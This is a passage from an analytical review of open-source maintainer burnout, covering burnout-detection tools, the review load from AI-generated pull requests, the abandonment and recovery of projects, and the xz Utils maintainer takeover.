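A new job could also produce both of the strongest signals, because someone who loses paid time for open source may make fewer commits and move the remaining work to evenings. Miller and colleagues' survival model linked job changes to departures, so this is a serious alternative explanation. Sanko and colleagues checked whether BurnRiSc simply identified the busiest people and found only a weak correlation between peak scores and overall activity (0.26), but this check doesn't distinguish burnout from a job change.

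Sanko and colleagues next plan to give contributors the Oldenburg questionnaire and compare the answers with their scores. In *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021) made a similar comparison for personality. They compared the traits that three programs inferred from developers' messages with questionnaires that 267 people had completed, and found an average error of 41%. Burnout may be easier to detect than personality, since BurnRiSc also uses working hours and activity. However, contributors increasingly use language models to write messages and code, which could hide changes in a person's wording or keep their commit count high after they have lost interest.

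### Why most warnings could be false

Suppose 5 out of 100 maintainers are burning out. If BurnRiSc detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 24% of the others, it flags 4 maintainers who are burning out and about 23 who aren't, so only about 15% of the people it flags are burning out.

In general, if p is the share of people burning out, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

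pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody knows for maintainers:

| Burning out | True flags per 100 people | False flags per 100 people | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| 20% | 16 | 19 | 45% |
| 40% | 32 | 14 | 69% |

Even if only 5% of people are burning out, a person BurnRiSc flags is three times as likely to be burning out as someone picked at random. But for half the flags to be right at that rate, BurnRiSc could flag no more than about 4% of the people who are well.

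The 24% false-flag rate may be too high. Sanko and colleagues counted any crossing in a comparison contributor's whole history, but for the disclosed cases they counted only the two years before disclosure. If the comparison contributors had eight years of history each, and the 11 who crossed the threshold did so once, about a quarter of those crossings would fall in any given two years. The false-flag rate for that period would then be about 6%, and the example with 5 people burning out would have 4 true flags and about 6 false ones. Some of the 11 may also have burned out without saying so, which would make their flags correct.

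However, the comparison group leaves out people whose activity collapsed, and a project using BurnRiSc would have such people too. BurnRiSc flagged 10 of the 12 in the test. If none of those 12 was burned out, it produced 21 false flags among 58 people, or 36%. The actual rate of false flags could therefore be well below or well above 24%, and a larger study would have to measure it over a fixed period.

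False alarms were also the main problem in an earlier attempt. *The Role of Emotions in Contributors Activity* (Garcia, Zanetti and Schweitzer, 2013) studied Gentoo, a version of Linux that had come to rely on one person to triage its bugs. That person left suddenly in 2008 after personal conflicts, and the project never handled bugs as quickly again. The researchers tried to use the emotional tone of a contributor's messages over five days to predict when that contributor would then go silent for a month.

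Of every 1,000 gaps between a contributor's messages in the bug tracker, 88 lasted a month or more. The method predicted 55 of these but also gave about 298 false warnings, so roughly 84% of its warnings were wrong. Both strongly positive and strongly negative messages raised the risk of silence, which makes it harder to read the warnings as signs of distress.

### Sudden departures

In *I Quit!*, Mulder, Di Penta and colleagues looked for "abrupt disengagement", in which someone has a bad experience and suddenly leaves. They combined code changes, mailing lists and issue discussions from six Apache projects. They counted a departure as abrupt if a language model gave the person's last message more than a 15% chance of being negative and the person was then silent for at least three months. 149 departures met both criteria.

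For each 30-day period, the researchers mapped who talked to whom and who changed the same files. They then looked for four patterns:

- Lone wolf: someone works in isolation from the other developers.
- Radio silence: communication between groups depends on very few people.
- Organisational silo: people work on related code without talking to each other.
- Black cloud: persistent communication problems between groups create mistrust.

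Logistic regression estimated how each pattern was related to the odds of an abrupt departure, holding the other patterns and the person's activity constant. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of leaving abruptly, and bold marks statistically significant results.

| Pattern | Next month | Next three months | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone wolf | **11.7** | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Radio silence | **3.1** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
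| Organisational silo | 0.8 | 1.4 | **1.8** |
| Black cloud | **0.14** | **0.32** | 0.9 |

Isolation had the strongest link with leaving in the next month, though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 53). People who sent more messages were less likely to leave. Contact with colleagues might help people stay, but people who have already decided to leave probably also write less.

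The study's evidence on overload is mixed. People who exchanged replies with more colleagues were more likely to leave within a year, which could reflect the burden of answering them. But those who connected otherwise separate groups were less likely to leave, and changing more lines of code didn't raise the risk. None of these measures counts requests from users, so the study doesn't test whether users' demands drive maintainers away.

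Some of the paper's results contradict its conclusions. It describes closeness to colleagues as protective, but in its table, people at a greater average distance from their colleagues had lower odds of leaving over one and three months. It also claims that black clouds double the long-term risk, but the one-year result shows no significant effect. The separate tables for the four patterns and for closeness contain identical figures for message counts, workload and the constant. Different models are unlikely to produce identical figures, so there may be a copying error.

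The definition of abrupt disengagement is also too broad. A message with a 16% chance of being negative is probably neutral or positive, and the study included people who contributed only once. Thrift, a tool that helps programs in different languages communicate, had 123 of the 149 cases, equivalent to 59% of its 208 developers. It's hard to believe that so many left angrily. The results may mostly describe how casual contributors left one project.

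Three months is also too short to tell whether somebody has left for good. *Bursts and Triggers* (Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a developer's chance of returning fell below 10% only after about 295 days. *Beyond the Grave* (2026) reviews research showing that some core developers come back after long absences, and that activity measures often fail to distinguish a break from a permanent departure.

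Qarkaxhija and colleagues used yearly periods to try to predict which developers in 51 projects would be inactive the following year. Their best model had a balanced accuracy of 75.8%, which is the average of its success rates for people who left and people who stayed. Guessing would give 50%. The strongest predictor was a person's longest recent gap between commits, while their total number of commits added almost nothing. The model mainly predicted that people who had already gone quiet would stay quiet, so its warning comes late for anyone hoping to help. BurnRiSc gives heavy weight to commit volume, but this doesn't contradict the result because it looks for a drop from a person's own past level.

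### Scoring people without their consent

Contributors publish their work for others to use and discuss, not for strangers to assess their mental health. Sanko and colleagues acknowledge that BurnRiSc raises questions of consent that they haven't resolved.

Developers accept much of the research done on their public work. *We do not appreciate being experimented on* (Feitelson, 2021) surveyed 168 developers and 56 researchers after a university team had sent deliberately faulty code to Linux maintainers. Most developers had little objection to researchers reading their discussions to understand technical issues. They were more reserved about research into their social interactions, and even more so about using machine learning to measure the tone of all their messages. One pointed out that software may misunderstand jokes and people writing in a second language. BurnRiSc has a similar weakness,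 since sarcasm was the main cause of errors when its creators checked the language scores by hand.

Feitelson asked only about statistics for a whole project, such as the percentage of negative comments. Developers would probably object more strongly to a burnout score for one person. Only 9% of the developers he contacted replied, so the survey may overrepresent those with strong views.

GitHub's rules don't clearly permit such scoring either. According to *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025), they let researchers use "public, non-personal information" if the resulting publications are open access, but a burnout score for an identifiable person probably counts as personal.

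Removing names only partly protects the people studied. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) warns that naming a repository, or sharing data that readers can trace, can identify people who never agreed to take part in a study. Sanko and colleagues withheld names and referred to repositories by number. But they published the month of each disclosure, and the disclosures are public posts, so a determined reader might still find some of them.

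The researchers argue that false alarms do little harm, because the right response to a flag is a brief, friendly check-in. They also say that a flag should prompt contributors to reflect on how they feel, and that nobody should use it to evaluate them. This is sensible, but the code is public, so the researchers can't enforce these rules. An employer could run the code on its staff, or a company could run it on the volunteers whose software it uses. If only 5% were burning out, 23 of every 27 people flagged would be wrongly suspected, and some might lose funding or responsibility as a result. A list of tired maintainers would also help an attacker trying to take over a project.

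People who knew about the scoring might avoid writing that they were tired, or they might hold evening commits until the morning. That would make the scores less accurate and discourage people from asking for help. The safest use is for maintainers to run BurnRiSc on their own records and decide whether to share the result.

### Too little history in young projects

BurnRiSc needs at least three years of a person's activity in a repository, so it can't score the maintainer of a two-year-old research tool. Relaxing this requirement wouldn't help much, because two years give only 24 monthly values. The first few may come from an intense period of building the tool, and BurnRiSc could wrongly treat the normal drop in commits afterward as disengagement. Two years also include only two summers and two of each annual conference deadline, so it's hard to tell a seasonal change from a lasting one.

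Projects with only one maintainer provide even less data. That person may commit changes directly instead of opening pull requests, so there is little data on merge times, rejections or abandoned work. Few outside contributions also mean few reviews to count, and someone working alone has little reason to write "we". There are no long-standing colleagues to compare the maintainer with, unlike in the ten repositories tested.

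Older projects can have the same problem after a handover. BurnRiSc measures each person's history, so it couldn't score a new maintainer who hadn't contributed before until they had stayed for three years.

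## What AI-generated contributions have done to maintainers

Language models have made it much quicker to write a plausible pull request or bug report, but somebody still has to check each one. Many maintainers say they now lose time to useless AI-generated contributions, which they call "AI slop". In 2025, popular projects received somewhat more pull requests than in the two years before, and merged a noticeably smaller share of those from one-time contributors. AI probably explains much of this, though this hasn't been proven. Researchers have not yet measured whether AI-generated contributions make more maintainers burn out.

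### Quick to write, slow to check

Writing a plausible code change used to take time and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many people sent one. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that AI tools have weakened this limit without giving reviewers any more time. A reviewer still has to work out whether the change is correct, whether it fits the rest of the software, and who will maintain it.

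Reviewers also learn less from a beginner's mistakes, which used to show what the beginner had misunderstood so that a mentor could help. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues had enjoyed helping beginners, but now felt that mentors were "doing free work for robots".

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds of change in the survey.

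| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tidying | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests | 80% | 62% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvements | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest gap was for restructuring, where tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour. Rahman and colleagues warn that these gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because respondents always answered about human-written code first and the question about AI mentioned human explanation.

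This caution takes time. Of the 200 people who described changes in how they review, 125 had adopted deeper checks, such as running the code themselves. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of about 279,000 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. The increase per change is fairly modest, but reviewers also have more changes to review. Some of the 239 respondents review colleagues' code at work, so the survey doesn't show how much of this extra work falls on volunteers.

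### What maintainers and mentors complain about

Afroz and colleagues call the problem "AI-DDoS", after an attack that floods a website with so many requests that it can't serve real visitors. To find out what people were complaining about, they read 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions from a mailing list for open-source mentors. They sorted the relevant passages into six themes:

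- more submissions than people can review (77 passages);
- submissions that look plausible but are poor (35);
- projects closing themselves off in response (33);
- contributors who send something and never engage with the project again (22);
- incentives to contribute for show, such as bounties and job applications (19);
- exhaustion among maintainers and mentors (19).

Some contributions were worse than careless code. One contributor submitted AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. Another opened a nonsensical AI-generated issue, then a pull request to "fix" it that deleted large blocks of working code.

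The counts don't show how common these problems are, because Afroz and colleagues searched for people discussing AI-generated contributions, and the worst-affected maintainers probably write about them most. The researchers accept this and use the accounts only to identify the problem.

Some of the accounts report burnout directly. One person on the mailing list wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout, apparently from mentoring. The paper dates the list's complaints about volume to March 2025 and those about exhaustion to March 2026. Long overload is likely to lead to exhaustion, but 119 emails are too few to establish a pattern.

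### How much changed in 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues then looked for the same problems in project records. They took 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) from a directory that helps newcomers find suitable tasks. These projects received 1.22 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 2023 to 2025, excluding those from accounts whose names marked them as bots.

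The researchers used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which learned the usual level and weekly variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024 and extended them into 2025. The estimated effect is the gap between what happened and this forecast:

| Difference from the 2025 forecast | Pull requests sent | Share merged | Issues opened | Share of issues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.8% | −1.1% | −8.1% | −3.4% |
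| Repeat contributors | +6.9% | −3.5% | −12.4% | −8.1% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% | +4.0% (not significant) | −10.3% |

The most striking result is the fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors, whom the study defines as people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. The rate was 0.09 below the forecast, a relative fall of 18.18%, so projects merged about 40% of these pull requests instead of about half. In the earlier example, where a review takes an hour and an accepted change saves three, the average time saved per review would drop from 30 minutes to 12.

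The increase in pull requests was far too small to call a flood. The projects received about 520 more a week than forecast, or fewer than two each. Only 25 of the extra pull requests came from one-time contributors, or about one per project every twelve weeks. Even with the lower merge rate, the average project turned down only about one more pull request from a one-time contributor every five or six weeks.

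Averages can hide a few badly affected projects. Weekly pull requests to Kibana, a tool for exploring data, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase more than a third as large as the estimated excess for all 294 projects. This increase may not have come from strangers, since nearly all the extra pull requests across the sample came from repeat contributors, a group that includes core developers as well as people who send dozens of poor changes. Some of the increase could be regular developers getting more done with AI.

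The merge rates are also inconsistent. If the rate fell by 3.5% for repeat contributors and 18.2% for one-time contributors, and the mix of the two barely changed, the overall rate should have fallen by roughly 4%, not 1.1%. This gap is big enough to make the precise figures doubtful, even though separate forecasts needn't add up exactly.

### Did AI cause the change?

Afroz and colleagues treat 2025 as the start of an "intervention" and present these results as evidence of a causal effect. That goes too far, because the forecast can show that 2025 was unusual but not why. They had no comparison group, since almost any public project can receive AI-generated contributions. They acknowledge that other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth, could have affected the results. A Reddit comment in their material suggests that a tough job market was encouraging people to collect contributions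 for their CVs. This could have brought in more poor pull requests even without AI, although AI makes them easier to produce.

The choice of year is also a problem. Reddit complaints about the quality of AI submissions date from April 2023, so the two baseline years already included some AI use. That probably makes the estimates too small, because the study compares heavy AI use with lighter use instead of with none. But the study uses 2025 partly because complaints clustered in that year, so worse figures for 2025 aren't surprising, whatever the cause.

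As a check, the researchers pretended that the change had begun in January 2024, when a sound method shouldn't find an effect. They found none for the total number of pull requests or their overall merge rate, which is reassuring, though the model had only one year of earlier data. They did find significant effects for issues, so something was already changing before 2025. The researchers ran this check only on the overall figures, not on the 18.18% result.

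Timing could explain part of the results for issues. Projects have had less time to fix a bug reported in December 2025 than one reported in 2023, so the share completed will look lower for recent issues. The paper mentions no correction for this and attributes the steep decline in late 2025 to AI tools that search for bugs. The bias should be smaller for pull requests, which projects usually decide on within days.

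If AI did lower the merge rate, the cause may be stricter maintainers rather than worse contributions. Maintainers who have seen a lot of slop may refuse borderline changes they would once have helped to improve. Newcomers would have fewer changes accepted in either case, but stricter maintainers might be spending less time on each one.

AI is still the most likely main cause, because the biggest fall was among the contributors people complained about most, and it happened as AI coding tools became routine. A stronger study would identify which pull requests used AI, or compare similar projects that were exposed to these tools at different times. Without such a study, the 18.18% is best read as how far 2025 departed from the previous two years.

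### The pull requests that maintainers flagged

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) takes a more direct approach by looking only at pull requests that maintainers called slop. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" and "ai spam" in their titles or labels. Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

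The number was at most 13 a month until September 2025, then reached 50 in October and 342 in May 2026. It stayed close to that level in June and July. The researchers point out that some of the rise may only reflect the spread of the word "slop".

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and half of those projects had fewer than five. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a tool for building command-line programs), accounted for 42% of the flagged pull requests. These counts are minimums, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them, but they suggest that the problem is very uneven across projects.

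Flagged pull requests don't look unusual. The median one changed two files, the same as in a 2014 study of ordinary pull requests, so filtering by size would miss most of them. Two thirds were linked to an existing issue. Only 14% of their authors said from the start that they had used AI, and another 2% or so admitted it after a maintainer asked.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. This figure is partly circular, because one of the labels in the search was "rejected ai" and people rarely label a change as slop if they mean to accept it. Among the flagged pull requests that projects refused, the median time to closure was about six and a half hours and the median number of comments was one. Many of these refusals may therefore have taken only a few minutes, although the time to closure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

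Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each contribution. The most common stated reasons were that it broke the project's AI policy (141) or that the changes made no sense to the maintainer (122). In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the contribution looked AI-generated, and some of those contributors may have written the code themselves. About 4% of contributors protested, but others may not have bothered to.

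The paper says that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests, but its own table lists 439 such cases, about a quarter. Most of these came from Transformers and Click; in the other projects, maintainers left about one in ten unexplained. Raskin and colleagues suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining themselves. The concentration in the two busiest projects fits that idea, but it would also fit a deliberate policy of not replying to slop, which might protect maintainers from exhaustion.

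### One in four pull requests?

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from survey respondents, who said that one in four incoming pull requests is low-quality AI slop. The survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

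Maintainers' other answers also suggest that large projects have been hit hardest. The Linux Foundation's press release *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers say contributions have increased since generative AI spread, rising to 69% on large projects. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* adds that 64% of large-project maintainers say AI-assisted contributions have lengthened reviews. On large projects, burnout has also replaced code quality as maintainers' main concern. That is a worrying sign, but the survey measured maintainers' concerns, not how many were burned out.

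The sample is small, and only some of the 234 maintain large projects. Many probably took part because they already cared about the subject. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, an open invitation to what appears to be the same survey, asked anyone interested to share their experience. The figures on AI policies also suggest a self-selected sample. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) reports that 35% of projects in the survey had a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and Zorz adds that another tenth banned them. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes in which only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects had any AI policy.

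The true share of slop is therefore probably well below one in four for most projects. It is probably still higher than Raskin and colleagues' search suggests, because that search counts only pull requests that someone labelled with particular words.

Three in four maintainers use AI themselves to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise changes or look for errors in their logic. People who use AI say it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. If that were true of every review, a maintainer could do about two thirds more reviews in the same hours. Yet reviews on big projects are taking longer, so the savings may be smaller than people think, or harder submissions may be using them up. Users do say AI saves less time on complex work, and about a fifth of developers say it slows them down on the hardest tasks.

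### How curl's security reports changed

Security reports are especially time-consuming to check, because a maintainer can't safely ignore one that might be real. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid people who found security flaws in it. Before AI-generated reports arrived in large numbers, roughly one in six submissions was valid, according to Afroz and colleagues. By July 2025 about one in twenty was, and at worst one in thirty, so the maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. The curl project ended its six-year-old bounty programme in January 2026.

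The reports then improved quickly. By April 2026, the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, said curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was instead receiving a growing number of very good ones, nearly all made with the help of AI. Ending the bounty probably discouraged people who were sending reports in the hope of easy money, but AI models also improved over the same period, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

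Better reports can mean more work for maintainers. Suppose a bogus report takes one hour to dismiss, while a real one takes eight hours to confirm, fix and announce. Thirty reports with one real flaw among them would take 37 hours, while ten reports with eight real flaws would take 66. The second batch is better for users because it leads to eight repairs instead of one. Maintainers may also find it more satisfying because they spend less time disproving false claims. But if nobody else can write the fixes, they could end up busier than before.

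In the statements Zorz reports, Stenberg doesn't mention the maintainers' hours or how they felt, so it's unknown whether curl's load became lighter. Even reports of real bugs can become a burden, as they did for Linux. Several people with similar tools may find the same flaw, and duplicates took up so much time that the project began redirecting AI-generated reports away from its private security list. The pressure could ease once AI has found most of the flaws in older code, but new code will bring new flaws.

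### Eleven remedies

To find out what projects could do, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, recruited through their own contacts and other interviewees. They drew 11 remedies from the interviews and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. They then divided the remedies into three groups. "Preservative" remedies protect existing review standards, "adaptive" ones adjust how a project handles contributions, and "transformative" ones change what it expects of contributors.

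| Remedy | Group | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks | Preservative | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Preservative | Low | 71% |
| Require people to disclose AI use | Adaptive | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Adaptive | Medium | 62% |
| Flag risky submissions, such as bursts from new accounts | Adaptive | Medium | 58% |
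| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | Adaptive | High | 48% |
| Share triage through rotas and community help | Adaptive | High | 34% |
| Check that contributors understand their changes | Transformative | Medium | 67% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Transformative | Medium | 60% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | Transformative | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or an endorsement | Transformative | High | 39% |

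Respondents seemed to care more about how much effort a remedy takes than which group it belongs to. At least 58% were likely to adopt each low- or medium-effort remedy, but fewer than half favoured each high-effort one. Sharing triage would most directly add people to the work, but it came last, perhaps because overloaded maintainers have no time to train helpers.

The survey asked what people would adopt, not what works. Automated checks catch code that fails its tests, but a human still has to catch low-quality AI-generated code that passes. Disclosure depends on contributors being honest, and they have a reason to hide their use of AI if a project treats AI-assisted code more harshly. Even so, over half of respondents in a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation behind many cloud-computing projects, wanted contributors to always disclose AI assistance.

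Maintainers disagree about using AI to filter contributions, although most already use it to help with vetting. One interviewee said language models were very poor at detecting each other's work. A maintainer who reads an AI summary can still overrule it, whereas an automatic filter could turn away a good newcomer before anybody notices.

Afroz and colleagues favour asking contributors to explain why a change is needed, how it works and what alternatives they considered. This should be easy for someone who has studied the project, but anyone sending changes to dozens of projects would have to do extra work for each. However, AI agents can write such explanations too, and may soon do so convincingly. The researchers want to know how quickly agents will learn to get past these checks.

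### Limits on who may send pull requests

GitHub has also given maintainers ways to reduce the number of pull requests they receive, two of which Raskin and colleagues describe. Maintainers have been able to turn pull requests off entirely since February 2026, and to limit how many a person without write access can have open at once since June 2026.

The second control would stop someone from opening dozens at a time, but it wouldn't help much with the slop in Raskin and colleagues' sample. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom sent just one. Even a rule allowing each author one pull request ever, across all projects, would have blocked at most 40%. GitHub's limit is much weaker because it applies only to open pull requests, and maintainers closed half of the refused ones within hours.

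Turning off pull requests would block the good ones too. Judging by the figures from the 294 projects, one-time contributors still had about 180 pull requests a week accepted in 2025. Afroz and colleagues also warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a project that closes itself to outsiders can look healthy for years while it runs out of people to replace its maintainers.

The concern is sensible, but they didn't measure it. Rahman and colleagues cite an older survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said it had put them off contributing. That shows refusal can discourage newcomers, but not how many would have become maintainers. To find out, researchers could compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar ones that stayed open, and count the new regular contributors in each over several years. They should also track whether the existing maintainers stayed,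 since a project may lose more if its only maintainer quits than if it turns away a few promising beginners.

Some projects restrict who can contribute without closing contributions entirely. Ghostty, a terminal program, has experimented with having trusted people vouch for new contributors, and Inspect Evals has its approved-contributor rule. Such rules still allow contributions from people willing to talk to the project first, but newcomers who know nobody there may struggle to get approval. When the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues suspected that a newcomer had sent a careless AI-generated change, 81% chose some form of special handling, but they too generally didn't favour closing it automatically.

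## Projects that stalled or were compromised when maintainers gave out

In two large studies, most projects that lost all their core developers never gained new ones. But people who abandon popular projects usually say they left because of a competitor, outdated software, or a lack of time or interest, and hardly ever blame users' demands. Overload mattered more in a few widely used projects with one or two active maintainers. Some of these stopped publishing fixes, one shut down, and a maintainer of another gave release rights to an attacker.

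### Why popular projects fail

Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, started with the 5,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. They found 618 that had gone a year without a commit or whose own documentation described them as abandoned. They emailed 414 developers to ask why they had stopped, and 118 replied. Another 36 had already explained themselves in their project's documentation. The researchers then set aside finished projects and those whose developers planned to return, which left 104 failures:

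| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor replaced it | 27 |
| It was no longer useful | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Developers fell out with each other | 3 |
| Legal problems or a company takeover | 3 |

Six projects had two reasons. The table doesn't list users' demands, and only one of the 154 original answers, from a developer who complained of trivial issues, was mainly about them.

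The researchers counted some overload as lack of time. One of their examples of that category was a sole maintainer who wrote that "there was a lot of feature requests and I didn't have enough time". But even if overload ended all 18 projects in that category, competitors would still have ended more. *MALTA* (2026) cites another survey, of developers who had archived their projects, in which the most common reasons were that alternatives had overtaken the project or that it had grown into a successor.

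When a project loses to a competitor, the harm is limited because its users can switch. The harm is greater when a maintainer leaves software that many people still need, but such cases are too rare to show up much in a survey of 104 projects.

Coelho and Valente also searched the failed projects' issues for rescue attempts. Two projects went to new owners, who made only minor changes. In five others, volunteers offered to help, but the owners didn't reply or didn't accept. Only two of the 104 had a separately developed copy that became popular in its own right. Because the sample included only failed projects, it can't show how often rescues work. In a separate check of 348 projects that had almost stopped, 182 failed within a year and 35 showed signs of recovery, 14 of them after attracting new core developers.

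### How often projects recover

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured recovery from the loss of core developers in 1,932 popular GitHub projects. It defined the core developers as the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of projects, that group was one person. It counted a project as having lost its core developers if each one's last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent commit.

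By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers, and 128 of those (41%) later gained at least one new one. In 86% of the projects that recovered, one person was responsible for the recovery. Nearly two thirds of the new core developers arrived within a year, and very few after three.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, most of them smaller, and found much worse outcomes. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered.

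Project size is probably only part of the explanation. Avelino and colleagues count a loss only if somebody else keeps committing for a year after the core developers stop, so a project doesn't count if its sole developer leaves and nobody touches the code again. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone with no commits for a year as gone, so their figures seem to include projects that fell silent. The 41% recovery rate is therefore likely to be too high, since it leaves out many projects that were abandoned for good. The 90% loss rate exaggerates the problem, because it can include finished software and developers who took a year off.

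Projects that recover may decline again. *Beyond the Grave* examined 750 scientific projects that had resumed after at least six months of inactivity. The most common outcome, at 32%, was a recovery followed by another decline. For just over half the projects, the researchers couldn't tell from public records why work had stopped.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed people who had revived projects, and 33 answered. Seventeen had stepped in because they used the software, while only five mentioned wanting to save it. Five said they had struggled to get access to the main repository, in some cases because the previous maintainers had vanished. Maintainers can prevent this by giving someone else access before they leave, but they have to choose the right person.

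### How an attacker gained control of xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches to the project's public mailing list.

In April 2022, an account under the name Jigar Kumar complained that patches were taking too long. In May, another, under the name Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for his slow replies and said that he had too little time and energy for the project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

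The messages became blunter in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited how much he could care about the project. He added that it was an unpaid hobby. Ens then suggested that he hand the project over, and Kumar pressed him again. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

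Jia Tan was soon accepting changes to xz Utils directly, and published a release in March 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. The backdoor was partly hidden in test files. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had mostly reached test editions of Linux, so the great majority of users were not affected.

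The messages, the handover of authority and the releases are all on public record, but Jia Tan's identity is not. No public evidence proves that the people behind Jia Tan also ran the Kumar and Ens accounts. Investigators infer that they did because the accounts had almost no other history online and fell silent once Jia Tan had gained authority. This is probably right, but the messages alone don't prove it, because they read like the ordinary impatience that researchers find in many popular projects.

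The claim that the pressure made Collin share control is also an inference. He had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and Jia Tan had earned trust by doing real work. An overstretched maintainer with only one willing helper might well have made the same choice without being pushed. Collin also didn't say that the project had burned him out, so the case isn't evidence that users' demands caused his health problems. It does show that an attacker could exploit a shortage of maintainers, and that more than two years of useful contributions didn't prove the helper was honest.

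### Three projects that stopped in 2025 and 2026

Ingress NGINX, External Secrets Operator and libxml2 were in wide use when their maintainers announced that they couldn't or wouldn't continue as before. Two of the three projects had new maintainers within months.

| | Ingress NGINX | External Secrets Operator | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active maintainers | One or two | Four, one of them regularly available | One |
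| Stated reasons | Too few maintainers and an insecure design | Too few maintainers | None in the final announcement; unpaid security work a few months earlier |
| Notice | About four months | None | About three months of limited fixes |
| What happened next | Closed in March 2026 | Two interim maintainers within three weeks; releases later resumed | Two new maintainers in December 2025 |

Ingress NGINX directs web traffic to applications running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), one or two people had developed it for years after work and at weekends. In 2024, they announced that they would wind it down and build a replacement, but even the announcement brought no new help, and the replacement never matured. A follow-up statement, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), cites research by the monitoring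 company Datadog finding that about half of cloud native environments relied on the tool.

The two statements differ somewhat on what went wrong. The first says that Kubernetes had exhausted its efforts to find the support that would make the project sustainable. The second says that the design had become so hard to secure that more resources would no longer have saved it. Both could be true if problems had built up over years without enough people. For example, users had once welcomed the freedom to insert their own configuration, which was later considered a serious security flaw.

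An interviewee on Open Source Security (2026) said that Kubernetes is mostly short of people who stay long enough to be trusted to review and approve changes. Companies have little incentive to employ them for a tool like Ingress NGINX, because it isn't "flashy".

*Ingress-nginx final releases* (Strong, 2026) announced the project's last versions on 13 March, including a fix for a newly found security flaw. The repository became read-only on 24 March (thiagocruzrj, 2026, *ingress-nginx Has Retired. No, You Can't Ignore This One*). Existing installations kept working, so their owners might not have noticed that fixes had stopped. No alternative was a drop-in replacement, though the software security company Chainguard offered its own patched version to users who contacted it (*Fork Yeah*).

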